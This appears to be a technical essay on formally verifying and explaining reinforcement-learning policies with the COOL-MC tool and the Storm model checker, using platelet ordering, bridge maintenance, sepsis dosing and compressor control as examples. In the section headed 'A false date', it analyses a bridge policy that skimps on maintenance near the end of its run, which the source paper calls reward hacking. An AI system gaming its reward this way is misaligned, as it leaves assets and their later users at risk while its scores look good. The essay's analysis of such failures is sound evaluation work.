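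Ruggeri and colleagues offer a partial answer, because their outcomes need not be part of the reward. The bank could predict how many patients will get old platelets after an order of 14 and after an order of six. But if the reward has no term for age, the difference cannot be a reason for the order. Listing it next to shortage and outdating would wrongly suggest that training took it into account.

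The explanation also depends on how finely someone divides the reward. If the bank split the shortage advantage of 5.0 into five equal parts, one per day, each part would be worth 1.0, which is too little to outweigh the 1.6 points of disadvantages. The minimal explanation would then name two of the days, although the policy and its order would be the same.

Errors in the components are harder to notice than errors in the total. If a network overstates the shortage penalty by two points and understates the outdating penalty by two, the total is right and so is the choice of action, but the explanation is wrong. Decomposition can also expose some errors that the total conceals. Juozapaitis and colleagues found large positive estimates for terms that could only be penalties, and traced them to the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights during training. This check only catches impossible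 values, so to catch plausible but wrong ones, an analyst has to test each component against simulated runs, as Patel and colleagues did. This is easy for a blood bank with a simulator. The analyst can start from the Friday stock, order 14 in a few thousand runs and six in a few thousand more, and average each penalty.

Even a correct component is an average, so it can hide a rare collapse just as the total can. Splitting by time and by event helps because it gives the probability of an empty shelf on each day, but Ruggeri and colleagues leave the full distribution of outcomes to future work. Daily probabilities also do not determine the probability over a longer period. If the shelf has a 2% chance of being empty on any given day, the chance that it is empty at least once in 100 days could be as low as 2%, if all the empty days fall in the same 2% of runs, or about 87%, if the days are independent.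 To find the actual figure, an analyst has to follow the induced chain from one day to the next.

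## Computing the probability of each outcome

Suppose a manager has to guarantee that the shelf runs empty in fewer than one in twenty 100-day periods. To check a policy against that limit, the manager needs the probability that the shelf runs empty at least once in 100 days. In *COOL-MC*, Gross computes such probabilities from the induced chain, for any event that an analyst can define in terms of the model's states.

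A bank can compute these probabilities without weighting one outcome against another. "An empty shelf in fewer than 5% of 100-day periods" means the same to a manager, a hospital and a regulator, even if they disagree about how much waste is as bad as a shortage. The events also don't have to appear in the reward. Haijema, van der Wal and van Dijk (2007), in *Blood Platelet Production*, derived an ordering rule with one target for young platelets and another for the total stock. Gross's penalty ignores age, but a bank could still use the chain to compute the probability that the shelf holds no unit with at least three days left.

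Someone still has to make value judgments when choosing the events, the period and the acceptable limit. A policy could meet a strict limit on empty shelves by wasting a great deal of blood, so the bank would need a limit on waste as well.

### Building the chain

The tool builds the chain one state at a time:

1. It starts from the initial state, which includes the weekday and the stock on the first morning.
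2. It feeds this state to the network, which returns an order.
3. It looks up every state that can follow this order in the MDP and stores each one with its probability.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each new state, skipping any that it has already handled or that can't affect the answer.
5. When no new states turn up, it passes the chain to Storm, a probabilistic model checker, which is a program that computes probabilities from such models without sampling.

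From the example Wednesday, the search finds the 13 possible Thursdays. Each has its own order and its own set of possible Fridays, but the same stock levels soon recur. If the query is about an empty shelf, the search can stop at any state where the shelf is empty, because the event has already happened.

This procedure uses only the network's outputs, so it works for any kind of network. It also leaves out most of the full model. The ranges of the variables allow about 12 billion combinations of weekday, stock, pending order and half of the day. The rules on storage and delivery reduce these to 1,684,220 states with about 20 million transitions. Under the trained policy, the chain for the stockout query has 5,209 states and 41,987 transitions.

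The reduction isn't always this large. Gross, Jansen and colleagues introduced the tool in a 2022 paper also titled *COOL-MC*. One of their tests used a grid on which an agent has to avoid moving obstacles. The full model had about 1.08 million states and 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. The induced chain still had a million states but only 29 million transitions, which Storm could handle.

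The chain covers only the states that the policy can reach from the start. If the manager overrides the policy and orders ten units instead of four, or a delivery fails, the bank may end up in a state outside the chain, where the computed probabilities no longer apply. An analyst can rebuild the chain from the new state, but the network could order badly there because its training may have included few states like it.

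### Writing a query and solving it by hand

Storm accepts queries in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for statements about the probability of events over time. Gross uses two operators, F for "eventually" and U for "until", and can limit either to a number of steps.

| Query | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P=?(F≤200 empty) | The probability that the shelf is empty at some point within 200 steps |
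| P≤0.05(F≤200 empty) | True if this probability is at most 5% |
| P=?(stock≥5 U≤200 empty) | The probability that the shelf becomes empty within 200 steps and that the stock was at least five units at every step before |
| T=?(F order14) | The average number of steps until the policy first orders 14 units |

An invented chain with three states is small enough to solve by hand. The states are whether a shelf is stocked, low or empty each morning, and each step is one day.

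| Today | Stocked tomorrow | Low tomorrow | Empty tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocked | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Low | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Let p_k(s) be the probability of an empty shelf within k days, starting from state s. It is 1 if the shelf is already empty. For the other two states, p_0 is 0 and

p_k(s) = Σ Tr(s, s′) · p_{k−1}(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible states s′ on the next morning. Within one day, the probability is 0.01 from a stocked shelf and 0.10 from a low one. Within two days, from a stocked shelf, it is

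0.95 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.0235

Repeating the calculation gives a 3.7% probability of an empty shelf within three days and 76% within 100 days. Without a time limit the probability is 1, because both states always leave some chance of an empty shelf the next day. Gross's model also runs without end, so the probability that an event "eventually" happens is of little use there without a step limit, since it mostly shows whether the event can happen at all.

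For the "until" query, let u be the probability that a stocked shelf becomes empty without first becoming low. Each day, the shelf empties with probability 0.01 and stays stocked with probability 0.95, in which case the probability is again u. So u = 0.95u + 0.01, which gives u = 0.2.

The expected times follow from two equations, where T_s is the average number of days until the first empty shelf from a stocked start, and T_l is the average from a low start:

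T_s = 1 + 0.95 T_s + 0.04 T_l

T_l = 1 + 0.70 T_s + 0.20 T_l

The solution is 70 days from a stocked start and 62.5 from a low one.

The 200-step calculation for Gross's chain is the same, but with thousands of states instead of three. Going through 42,000 transitions 200 times takes about eight million multiplications, which is very little work for a computer.

### Results for the platelet policy

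| Within 200 steps | Trained policy | Best possible in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Empty shelf | 2.9% | about 3 in 10 billion |
| Full store | 1.05% | 0 |

Storm computes the best possible values from the full model, where it can search over all policies instead of checking one. Gross could do this because the model is small enough. *COOL-MC* recommends the induced chain for larger models, where the full search would run out of memory.

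The trained policy would pass a test with a 5% limit, at least over 100 days. Gross also computed both probabilities for periods from 150 to 400 steps. They rise by an average of 10 to 11% of their value with every 25 extra steps, which is close to what a constant weekly risk would produce. At this rate, the chance of at least one empty shelf in a year is about 10%, so a limit means little unless it states the period. The steady growth also suggests that the starting stock, which Gross doesn't give, has little influence on the result.

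Next, Gross labeled each state with the order the policy places there and computed the average time until each order size first occurs. Most of the 31 sizes occur fairly soon. Seven never occur, although the paper later gives the number as six. An order of 19 units first occurs after about 400 million steps on average, or roughly 550,000 years.

Gross concludes that the policy has a diverse ordering strategy. The evidence for this is weak, because the time until an order first occurs doesn't show how often it occurs. The policy might order some amount once in the first week, because of the starting stock, and hardly ever again. The long-run share of days with each order would be better evidence, and an analyst could compute it from the same chain.

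The manager can use the list of unused orders to spot problems. If the screen shows a recommended order of 19 units, or a size that the policy never orders, the manager can be fairly sure that either something is wrong with the stock data or the bank is in a state that the chain doesn't cover.

### What "empty" and "full" count

Gross calls the 2.9% a stockout probability, but the label "empty" only means that the total stock in a state is zero. Deliveries arrive before the model records the next state, so the state after any day with an order contains at least the new units, no matter how many patients went without the day before. A state can therefore be "empty" only after a day with no order, which means on Sunday and Monday mornings and on the morning after any weekday when the policy orders nothing.

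On the example Wednesday, demand has about a 1.7% chance of exceeding the 14 units on the shelf. Over 14 such Wednesdays, the chance of unmet demand on at least one day would be 22%. The query would count none of these days, because the four units on order arrive each time.

The label can also count a day as a shortage when every patient was served, if demand matched the stock exactly or the last few units expired that night. So the probability of unmet demand could be higher or lower than 2.9%, but it is probably higher because the label misses nearly all shortages on the five busiest days of the week.

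The average reward gives only a loose upper bound on shortages. If shortages accounted for all of it, the policy would fall short by 0.66 units a week, or 1.8% of demand. For the real Dutch bank, *Blood platelet production with breaks* reports that better ordering rules could cut shortages from 1% to 0.1%. If those percentages are also shares of demand, the network might be much better than the bank's old practice or clearly worse, and we can't tell which from the 2.9%.

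The label "stockout probability" can be very misleading under an unusual policy. Suppose the bank orders one unit each day from Monday to Thursday and fills the store to its limit on Friday. It then starts every Saturday with at least 26 units against an average weekend demand of five, so the chance of an "empty" state on any given weekend is below one in ten billion. But by Friday morning the previous weekend's stock has expired, and there is usually one unit on the shelf for an average demand of 6.5. Most of Friday's patients would get nothing, even though the policy's stockout probability would be close to zero.

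This also affects how to read the best possible value of 3 in 10 billion, which is the lowest probability any policy can achieve for the label. A bank wouldn't necessarily want a policy that comes close to it. The network was trained to minimize a cost that includes weekday shortages and waste, so the gap between 2.9% and the minimum doesn't by itself show that training went badly.

"Full" is even further from its intended meaning. Gross treats it as a sign of potential waste. Stock and order together may not exceed 30 units, so the store can only be full the next morning if the order brings the total to exactly 30, nobody needs platelets that day and nothing expires. The chance of no demand on a Wednesday is about one in 3,000. Even a policy that ordered up to the limit every weekday would reach a "full" state in at most 21% of 100-day periods. Units can also expire when the shelf is nearly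 empty, so the 1.05% is almost useless for judging how much blood the bank throws away.

Gross's wording suggests that one optimal policy achieves both best values in the table. A model checker normally minimizes one probability at a time, so the two values may come from different policies. The conflict is small in this case, because a policy that never lets stock and order exceed 29 units can't produce a "full" state, and the spare unit hardly changes the chance of an empty shelf. In general, though, an operator shouldn't assume that one policy can achieve the best values for two events.

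Better labels would solve most of these problems. An analyst could add a yes-or-no variable for whether demand exceeds stock, and another for whether any stock expires. Each would at most double the number of states. The analyst could also use the same chain to calculate the average shortage and the average waste separately, by weighting each day's expected values by the probability of each state.

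### How many stockouts come with a warning

To find out whether a manager would see a stockout coming, Gross also computed the probability that the shelf becomes empty within 200 steps without the stock first dropping below five units. This probability is 1.5%, about half of the 2.9% probability of a stockout overall. Gross concludes that roughly half of all stockouts follow a gradual decline, which gives an operator time to step in, and that the other half come without warning.

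The query can't support the first part of this conclusion because "until" applies to the whole run from the first day. If stock dips to four units in week two, recovers, and then drops from ten to zero in week twelve, the query counts that stockout as having had a warning, even though the dip was ten weeks earlier.

The effect can be large. In the three-state chain, about two thirds of first stockouts follow a morning on which the shelf was well stocked, even though the "until" query gave 20%, which suggests that 80% come with a warning. Before its first stockout, the shelf is stocked on 66.7 mornings on average and low on 3.3. Each stocked morning has a 0.01 chance of being followed by an empty one, so the chance that the first stockout comes straight after a stocked morning is 66.7 × 0.01, or about 67%.

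For Gross's policy, at least half of the stockouts happen without a recent warning, and the true share may be higher. An analyst could find the true share by adding a variable for whether stock was low on the previous morning and computing how often the shelf goes from "not low" to "empty".

The risk at the five-unit threshold also depends on the day. With five units on a Saturday morning, the chance of running out by Sunday is about 3%, but with five on a Sunday morning, the chance of running out by Monday is 23%, which a manager would hardly call safe.

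A warning on a Sunday wouldn't help much anyway, because the next delivery is on Tuesday. The only remedy is an emergency order, which the model leaves out. According to *Demand Forecasting for Platelet Usage* (2021), urgent same-day deliveries are frequent because demand varies so much. The 2.9% therefore applies to a bank that places no emergency orders.

### Exact and sampled probabilities

An analyst could also estimate these probabilities by simulation, by counting the 100-day runs in which the shelf becomes empty. For a true probability p and n runs, the estimate will be within

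1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

of p in about 95% of cases. To get within half a percentage point of 2.9%, the analyst needs about 4,300 runs. To show only that the probability is below 5%, about 1,000 would nearly always be enough. A computer can do this quickly, and the simulator can record unmet demand directly. For an event this common, exact computation offers little that sampling can't.

Estimating the probability of a rare event by sampling takes many runs. If the probability is one in a million, an estimate within 10% of the true value takes about 380 million runs. Estimating the platelet model's lowest possible stockout probability with the same relative precision would take more than a trillion. In another paper, *COOL-MC*, Gross computed a probability of about one in a million for a bridge maintenance policy in under a minute.

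Sampling also can't establish that something never happens. If the policy never orders 19 units in 10,000 simulated runs, the analyst can only conclude that the chance of such an order within a run is probably below 0.03%. With the chain, the analyst can distinguish extremely rare orders from orders the policy can't place at all.

Both approaches depend on the same assumptions. If the demand figures are wrong, the probabilities will be wrong too, and neither more simulation runs nor the chain's greater precision will correct them.

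### A model and a real blood bank

The main objection to this approach is that the probabilities are exact only for the model of the blood bank. Gross acknowledges that a policy checked against one region's demand may not suit another region.

Small errors in the demand estimate can have large effects on the estimated probability of rare events. Suppose a bank starts every Saturday with 14 units and none expire over the weekend. If weekend demand averages five units, the shelf will be empty by Monday morning in about 0.07% of weeks, so the probability of at least one empty shelf in 14 weeks is about 1%. If demand is 20% higher, the weekly figure rises to 0.36% and the 14-week figure to 5%. An error that would barely change the average cost could be enough to break the manager's limit.

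Grouping the pools in fours also distorts demand. The standard deviation of a Poisson distribution is the square root of its mean, so a weekly demand of 36 units has a standard deviation of six units, or 24 pools. If the bank's demand followed a Poisson distribution in single pools, with a mean of 144, the standard deviation would be 12. Demand in Gross's model would then be twice as variable as in the real bank, which on its own would make the stockout probability too high. Cutting demand off at 20 units lowers that probability. An ordinary Poisson distribution would exceed the limit on about one Wednesday in 10,600, so the cutoff hardly affects a probability like 2.9%, but it could substantially change one like 3 in 10 billion.

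The model also repeats the same week forever. Real blood banks have to plan for Easter and Christmas, when production stops, and *Blood platelet production with breaks* describes how to do this as a practical question that managers still had. Haijema and his colleagues found that a simple rule that took the break into account could still keep both shortages and waste below 1%. Gross's network observes only the weekday, so it can't adjust for an upcoming holiday.

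In Gross's model, all platelets arrive with five days of shelf life left. This assumption may be reasonable for a regional bank that makes its own platelets, but hospitals can't rely on it. *Many happy returns* uses deliveries to a London hospital to estimate a distribution of remaining life for each weekday. *Platelet Inventory Management with Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2023) found considerable uncertainty in the age of deliveries to hospitals in Hamilton, Ontario, and treats the hospital's own ordering decisions as one influence on it.

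An analyst can respond to these objections with a parameter sweep, which means changing a number in the model, such as Wednesday's demand, then rebuilding the chain with the same network and running the query again, without retraining the policy. Gross suggests this for seasonal changes and pandemics, but reports no sweep over demand for the platelet policy. A manager can easily read off from a sweep how much demand would have to rise before the policy breaks a limit. But a sweep covers only the changes that someone thinks to try, and problems can come from several small errors at once.

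Interval models cover many combinations of errors at once. The analyst gives a range for each transition instead of a single probability, and the model checker computes the lowest and highest probability of the event that these ranges allow. Suppose the bank knows only that the chance of going from stocked to empty overnight in the three-state chain is between 0.5% and 2%. The probability of an empty shelf within three days is then between 2.3% and 6.6%, instead of exactly 3.7%. If the limit is 5%, the bank can't tell from its data whether the policy meets it, and the manager should know this before deploying the policy. If every transition has a wide range, the result may be too imprecise to use.

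Gross, Jansen and colleagues use a similar idea for inaccurate observations. One of their policies drives a taxi that must not run out of fuel. If the fuel gauge can't distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10, the tool allows any action that the policy would take at one of these levels and computes the best and worst results. A blood bank whose stock records are sometimes off by a unit or two could check its policy the same way.

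The tool also requires a policy without memory, so it can't directly check one that orders more after a busy week. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* suggests adding the relevant history to the state. That works, but even recording yesterday's demand, which has 21 possible values, could multiply the number of states by up to 21.

This growth in the number of states, known as state explosion, is the main technical problem. In the obstacle test, *COOL-MC* took 65 minutes to build a chain of 1.8 million states and five minutes to check it, but failed at three million states. Counting single pools instead of groups of four would make each of the five stock counts four times as fine, which could multiply the number of stock combinations by about a thousand. If the platelet chain grew that much, it would have five million states, even without blood types.

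Statistical model checking draws runs from a simulator instead of building the chain, and stops when there are enough to decide, with a chosen error rate, whether a probability is above or below a limit. The policy can have memory, and the simulator can be as detailed as the bank likes. In related work, Van Dijk and colleagues computed an exact optimal policy for a reduced model, derived a simple rule from it, and then used simulation to check their results with several blood types and an uncertain supply. Unless the event is very rare, a sampled probability from a detailed simulator may well be more useful to an operator than an exact one from a model that leaves out holidays and emergency orders.

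After deployment, a bank can also check the model against its own demand records. Counting stockouts would be much slower, because the model predicts a 2.9% chance of one per 100 days, or about one every nine or ten years. It predicts demand of 144 units over four weeks, with a standard deviation of 12, so a 20% increase, which adds 29 units, would usually stand out after a month or two. The analyst can then update the demand figures and recompute the probabilities.

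## Measuring which inputs drive the decisions

The probabilities from the induced chain hold only while the network receives the inputs that the model supplies. Networks with the same chain can rely on different inputs. If a database fault stops the blood bank from recording its morning delivery, a network that uses the fresh stock may place very different orders from one that uses the older units, and the manager can't tell from the chain which kind the bank has.

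Telling operators which inputs a policy depends on helps them decide which records to check most carefully. They can also watch for days when something the policy ignores becomes important. An odd dependence can also expose a fault in training before the fault does any harm.

Managers answer for outcomes, but they still have reason to care which inputs the network uses. A real bank will sooner or later have a broken record or an unusual month, and what happens then depends on those inputs. If the bank always behaved like the model, it wouldn't matter how the network arrived at its orders as long as the shelf stayed stocked.

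### What each method measures

An input can affect the action the policy selects, the estimated future reward, or the outcome for the blood bank. The common methods differ in which of these effects they measure.

Gradient saliency measures how much the network's output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount:

saliency_i(s) = |∂f(s)/∂s_i|

Here f is the network's output in state s. An order is a whole number of units, so a tiny change in stock usually doesn't change the order. For a policy like this, the gradient has to be computed from the scores the network gives to the possible orders. A high saliency means that a small change in the input changes the scores noticeably, but the order may not change.

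To compute permutation importance, an analyst shuffles one input's values among the recorded states, leaves the other inputs alone, and counts how often the chosen action changes.

Gross prunes an input by setting to zero all the weights that connect it to the network's first layer. Because that layer multiplies each input by its weights and adds up the results, pruning has the same effect as feeding in a zero for that input in every state. Gross then rebuilds the induced chain and recomputes the probability of an outcome, such as an empty shelf.

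Coarsening rounds an input's values to a few levels, again followed by a new chain. It tests whether the policy needs the input's precision, not whether it needs the input at all.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs. If v(C) is the result when only the inputs in the set C are known, the share of input i is

φ_i = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

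where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i. This amounts to revealing the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the difference that input i makes when its turn comes.

Suppose the policy's average order is seven units, but this Friday, with stock low, it orders 16. Knowing only that it is Friday would raise the expected order to 11, and knowing only that stock is low would raise it to ten. The weekday therefore adds four units if it is counted first and six if it is counted after the stock, so its share is the average, five. Low stock adds three or five, so its share is four. Together the two shares account for the nine extra units.

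The analyst can choose what v measures. If v is the order, the shares explain the action. SVERL, an earlier method, divides up the expected return. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that this can't show why an agent prefers one action to another. They instead divide the difference in Q-value between the best action and an alternative among the inputs. Reward decomposition splits the same difference by objective. They tested their method on small problems, such as grid worlds and a simulated taxi, and only with fully trained policies, because a half-trained agent's Q-values are too unreliable.

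| Method | Change to the input | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | A tiny amount | The network's scores |
| Permutation importance | Values from other states | The chosen action |
| Pruning | Zero in every state | An outcome, in Gross's use |
| Coarsening | A rounded value | An outcome, in Gross's use |
| Shapley values | From unknown to known, in every combination | An action, a value or a gap between two actions |

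Calculating Shapley values for eight inputs means evaluating 256 sets of inputs. With 47 inputs there are about 140 trillion sets, so programs evaluate a sample. They also have to fill in the inputs left out of each set, usually with values from other states, and this can produce combinations that never occur, such as a Monday morning with a fresh delivery. Permutation can produce them too. A network's response to an impossible state is weak evidence of how it makes real decisions.

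### Zero is also a stock level

In *COOL-MC*, Gross pruned the platelet network's inputs one at a time. The paper gives the effects as relative changes, which work out to roughly these probabilities over 200 steps:

| Pruned input | Empty shelf | Full store |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 1.05% |
| x5 (five days left) | 33% | 1.0% |
| x4 (four days left) | 29% | 1.3% |
| x2 (two days left) | 2.0 to 2.9% | 1.2% |
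| x1 (last day) | 2.0 to 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Weekday | 2.0 to 2.9% | little change |
| Pending order | 2.9% | 1.05% |

Pruning x5 raised the stockout probability by 1,048%, and pruning x4 raised it by 883%. Gross concludes that the policy relies heavily on information about fresh stock to prevent shortages.

But zero is a meaningful value for these inputs. An x5 of zero means that nothing arrived this morning, and a weekday of zero means Monday. Pruning x5 therefore shows how the policy performs when its input falsely indicates, every day, that nothing arrived, rather than how it performs without the information.

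The direction of the effect is also strange. A manager who thought nothing had arrived would order more, which should make stockouts rarer. Something like this does seem to happen with the oldest units. When Gross hid x1 or x2, stockouts fell and full stores became more common, as they would with larger orders. Gross attributes the drop in stockouts to "minor decision noise" from these inputs, but larger orders seem a simpler explanation.

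The fresh classes usually hold much more stock, so hiding them could lead the network to order more than the store has room for. In the paper on bridge maintenance, Gross explains that the simulator replaces an unavailable action with the first one available. If the platelet runs used the same rule, an oversized order would probably become an order of zero. An "empty" state can only follow a day without an order, so this replacement could cause the extra stockouts. Alternatively, the network may order badly when it receives combinations of inputs that were absent from its training. A list of the pruned network's orders would show which explanation is correct.

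The result still shows what would happen if the bank's software reported no fresh stock every morning. The chance of an "empty" state within 100 days would be about one in three. An analyst could measure how much the policy relies on the information in x5 by replacing it with values drawn from other days with the same weekday. Training a new network without x5 would instead test whether any policy needs it.

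Pruning the pending order changed nothing, perhaps because that input adds no information to the stock figures. By the time the policy places its next order, yesterday's order has arrived and become x5, so the pending-order input is either zero or a copy of x5, depending on whether the encoding clears it. This explanation is simpler than Gross's suggestion that the policy learned to infer what it needed from the stock.

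The weekday is partly redundant too. Since nobody orders on weekends, x4 and x5 are always zero on a Monday morning. On a Wednesday x2 and x3 are zero, and on a Friday x1 is zero. A network can often infer the day from which inputs are zero. Gross reports that the policy attends mainly to the age of the stock and not to the weekday, but the ages contain most of the weekday information. When two inputs carry the same information, pruning either one may have little effect, even if pruning both would harm the policy.

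Gross also used permutation to label each state with its most important input, and computed how long the bank takes on average to reach the first state with each label. In the starting state, the most important input is the oldest stock, x1. The pending order first becomes the most important input after about 9.5 steps, even though pruning it had no effect. This is probably because the labels cover both halves of the model's day. After the policy has placed its order, the pending order is no longer zero, but no decision remains to be made. Shuffling can also move these nonzero values into morning states, where they never occur.

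### Gradients depend on units

The bridge paper, *COOL-MC*, uses gradients and coarsening on a policy that maintains three bridges for 20 years. Each bridge has a condition from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). Every year the policy chooses no maintenance, minor maintenance, major maintenance or replacement for each bridge, at a cost of 0, 1, 2 or 4, from a budget of ten per four-year cycle. A run ends early if any bridge fails, which has a probability of 3.55%. The best possible policy would have no failures. Gross made up many of the deterioration rates, so these figures don't describe real bridges.

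Gross averaged the gradients over all 22,394 states that the policy can reach. The last column of this table multiplies each gradient by the input's range, which assumes that the network receives unscaled inputs. The table omits a technical flag, which ranked last.

| Input | Range | Mean gradient | Gradient × range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 0–20 | 2.53 | 50.6 |
| Year within budget cycle | 0–3 | 2.41 | 7.2 |
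| Condition of bridge 1 | 0–9 | 2.09 | 18.8 |
| Remaining budget | 0–10 | 1.46 | 14.6 |
| Condition of bridge 2 | 0–9 | 1.28 | 11.5 |
| Condition of bridge 3 | 0–9 | 0.88 | 7.9 |

A gradient gives the change in output per unit of input, so it depends on the unit. If the blood bank recorded its stock in single pools instead of groups of four, a network that placed the same orders would have gradients a quarter as large. In the bridge table, the position in the budget cycle ranks second by raw gradient but last after adjusting for range, because one step is a third of that input's range, while one year is only a twentieth of the planning period.

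The problem is worse when the inputs measure different physical quantities. *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (Butt, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the inputs of a controller for a building's battery. Air pressure ranges from 950 to 1,025 hectopascals and the price of electricity from −1 to 20 euros per kilowatt-hour. A one-unit increase is trivial for air pressure but very large for price, so raw gradients would tend to exaggerate the importance of price.

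Multiplying by the range is only a rough correction, because a gradient measures the effect of tiny changes and may not hold across the range. An input's typical variation would be a better multiplier. The averages in the table also give an almost impossible state the same weight as a common one. The gradient for the year has a standard deviation of 7.9, three times its mean, so a few states probably account for much of the year's high rank.

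### Whether the bridge results conflict

The three bridges are rated on the same scale, so units can't explain why bridge 1 has the largest gradient. Gross describes this as a bias towards bridge 1. But when Gross reduced bridge 1's condition rating to three levels, replacing ratings of 0 to 3 with 2, 4 to 6 with 5, and 7 to 9 with 7, the failure probability went from 3.547% to 3.542%. The policy seems to depend more on bridge 1 than on the others, yet it performs no worse when that bridge's rating is much less precise.

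These results are compatible. The three levels still separate a good bridge from a poor one, and that may be all the policy needs. The scores may also change without changing the action, and a different action may not change the chance of failure. The failure probability also covers all three bridges, so if most failures happen on bridge 3, even a bad policy for bridge 1 would have little effect on it.

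Gross's inference that coarse inspections of bridge 1 would be sufficient goes a little too far. The rounding makes a bridge rated 8 or 9 appear as a 7, which could lead to more maintenance than necessary. Gross reports the failure probability of the coarsened policy but not its spending, so the same safety might cost more. The paper also doesn't coarsen the ratings of the other two bridges, which would be the natural comparison.

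Gross then looked only at states where one bridge was in poor condition and the others in good condition. When bridge 1 was the worst, its condition had the largest gradient, at 2.74. When bridge 2 was the worst, bridge 1's condition still had the largest gradient, at 1.43, compared with 1.11 for bridge 2's. When bridge 3 was the worst, its condition ranked sixth. Gross sees this as a possible gap in the policy's coverage of bridge 3.

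The gradient for a bridge's rating can be small even if the policy maintains that bridge regularly. If the policy would repair bridge 3 at a rating of either 2 or 3, the exact rating makes no difference and the gradient can be close to zero. The policy's most common action, chosen in 33.6% of states, is minor maintenance on bridges 1 and 2 and major maintenance on bridge 3. This looks more like routine work on bridge 3 than neglect of it.

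However, that action costs four a year, so a budget of ten pays for only two years of it in each cycle. If the policy picks it again with only two left in the budget, the simulator substitutes the first available action, which is no maintenance on any bridge. So the network's choices may overstate the work that gets done. An analyst could use the same chain to compute each bridge's failure probability separately, which would show much more directly whether bridge 3 is at risk.

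### A false date

In another test, Gross gave the network the wrong year. Years 0, 4, 8 and 12 became 16, years 1, 5, 9 and 13 became 17, and so on, so the date always fell in the last budget cycle while the bridges aged normally. The failure probability rose to 7.5%. When Gross substituted dates from earlier cycles, the probability stayed at the baseline.

The policy has learned to save on maintenance near the end of a run, when the damage won't show before the run finishes. Gross calls this reward hacking, meaning that the policy collects reward in a way its designers didn't want.

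But it may be the best behavior under this reward. The policy earns 1 − cost/12 for each year that doesn't end the run. The step into year 20 earns nothing, whether the bridges are standing or not. An unmaintained bridge loses at most one level a year, so a bridge rated 4 at the start of year 16 can't fail before that final step. From then on, spending money on a bridge rated 4 or better only reduces the reward, so an optimal policy would stop maintaining such bridges.

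Many people would call this behavior reward hacking even if it is optimal, but the remedy depends on which reading is right. If the policy is already doing what the reward favors, more training won't help and might make the neglect worse. The designers would have to reward the condition of the bridges at year 20 or remove the date from the inputs.

The network may also have received unfamiliar combinations of inputs, such as year 16 with bridges that had just opened. The earlier cycles are good evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, because they create similar mismatches and had no effect. However, no action in year 19 can affect the reward, so training never corrects the network's choices for that year, and they may be close to arbitrary. The false dates cause the network to make those choices every fourth year. Running the test again with 18 in place of 19 would show how much of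 the increase comes from this.

On balance, the reward best explains the result, though untrained choices in year 19 may have contributed. The failure probability is still 3.5% with correct dates, so the 7.5% is not a forecast. The neglect would mostly affect whoever takes over the bridges after year 20, so an infrastructure manager should ask for a figure for the bridges' condition at that point.

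### Past doses and the patient's condition

The policy in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* chooses doses for intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It picks one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The model comes from about 17,000 patient records, which its creators grouped into 716 typical conditions, each described by 47 measurements. In the model, 87.5% of patients survive under the trained policy, the highest rate any policy can achieve, compared with 63.3% under the worst possible policy.

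Pruning the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours lowered survival more than pruning any other input, and by permutation it was the most important input in 93.4% of states. Gross concludes that the policy relies mostly on past doses and not on the patient's changing condition. Survival results alone don't reveal this problem. The policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose, which could fail for patients whose past treatment doesn't match their condition in the usual way.

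The concern is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Past fluids ranked first in 93.4% of states, but the ranking doesn't show how much more they mattered than the other inputs. If shuffling past fluids changed the dose in 30% of trials and shuffling each of the other 46 inputs changed it in 25%, past fluids would rank first everywhere, yet the other inputs together could easily matter more. Several of the measurements also overlap. Organ failure affects both laboratory values and severity scores, so when one of them is shuffled, the network can still use the others. Past fluids may have no such substitute. A fairer test would shuffle all the measurements of the patient's condition together and compare the effect with that of shuffling past doses.

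Gross's training method may have encouraged this dependence. The network first learned to copy an optimal policy, and during further training a safety filter replaced every suboptimal dose with an optimal one. There are only 716 possible sets of measurements, so the network only has to recognize which set it has received, and past fluids may make the sets easy to tell apart. It then gives the right doses for the patient's condition in the model, even if it hardly uses the measurements that a doctor would consider most important.

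The dependence could become dangerous with real patients, who won't match any of the 716 sets exactly. The model's creators warn against using it to guide medical practice, so for now the case is mainly an example of how a policy with a perfect score can rely on inputs that its users would question. Doctors would also want to consider past fluids, but they would expect the dose to change when blood pressure fell.

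### Several methods on one controller

Engineers can check that kind of expectation directly by changing one input and watching the output, which they call probing. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) combines probing with gradients and Shapley values to examine a policy that controls a factory's compressed air system. The factory has one fixed-speed and two variable-speed compressors. The policy receives the air pressure, a forecast of demand and the current level of each compressor. The team trained versions with forecasts of one, three or five steps, each lasting five seconds, and a simpler version with one compressor.

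To probe the policy, they fixed the pressure at values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar and raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. At lower pressures, the policy increased its output as demand rose. The increase was smooth with one compressor and came in jumps with three, as expected when another machine starts. An engineer can compare such a curve with experience without knowing what a gradient is, but the curve covers only the combinations that someone chose to test.

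The gradients, averaged over 800 random states, ranked pressure first in every version, as did the Shapley values for 120 states. Both methods usually ranked the first forecast value second. They differed on the version with three compressors and a three-step forecast, where only the Shapley values ranked the level of the first compressor above the forecast. Both rankings could be correct. A fixed-speed compressor switches on at a threshold, so its level might matter a lot across its whole range but hardly at all for a tiny change.

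Bezold and colleagues scaled the inputs to comparable ranges, which avoids the worst problem with raw gradients. Still, agreement between the methods is limited evidence, because both used randomly generated states that may not occur in the factory.

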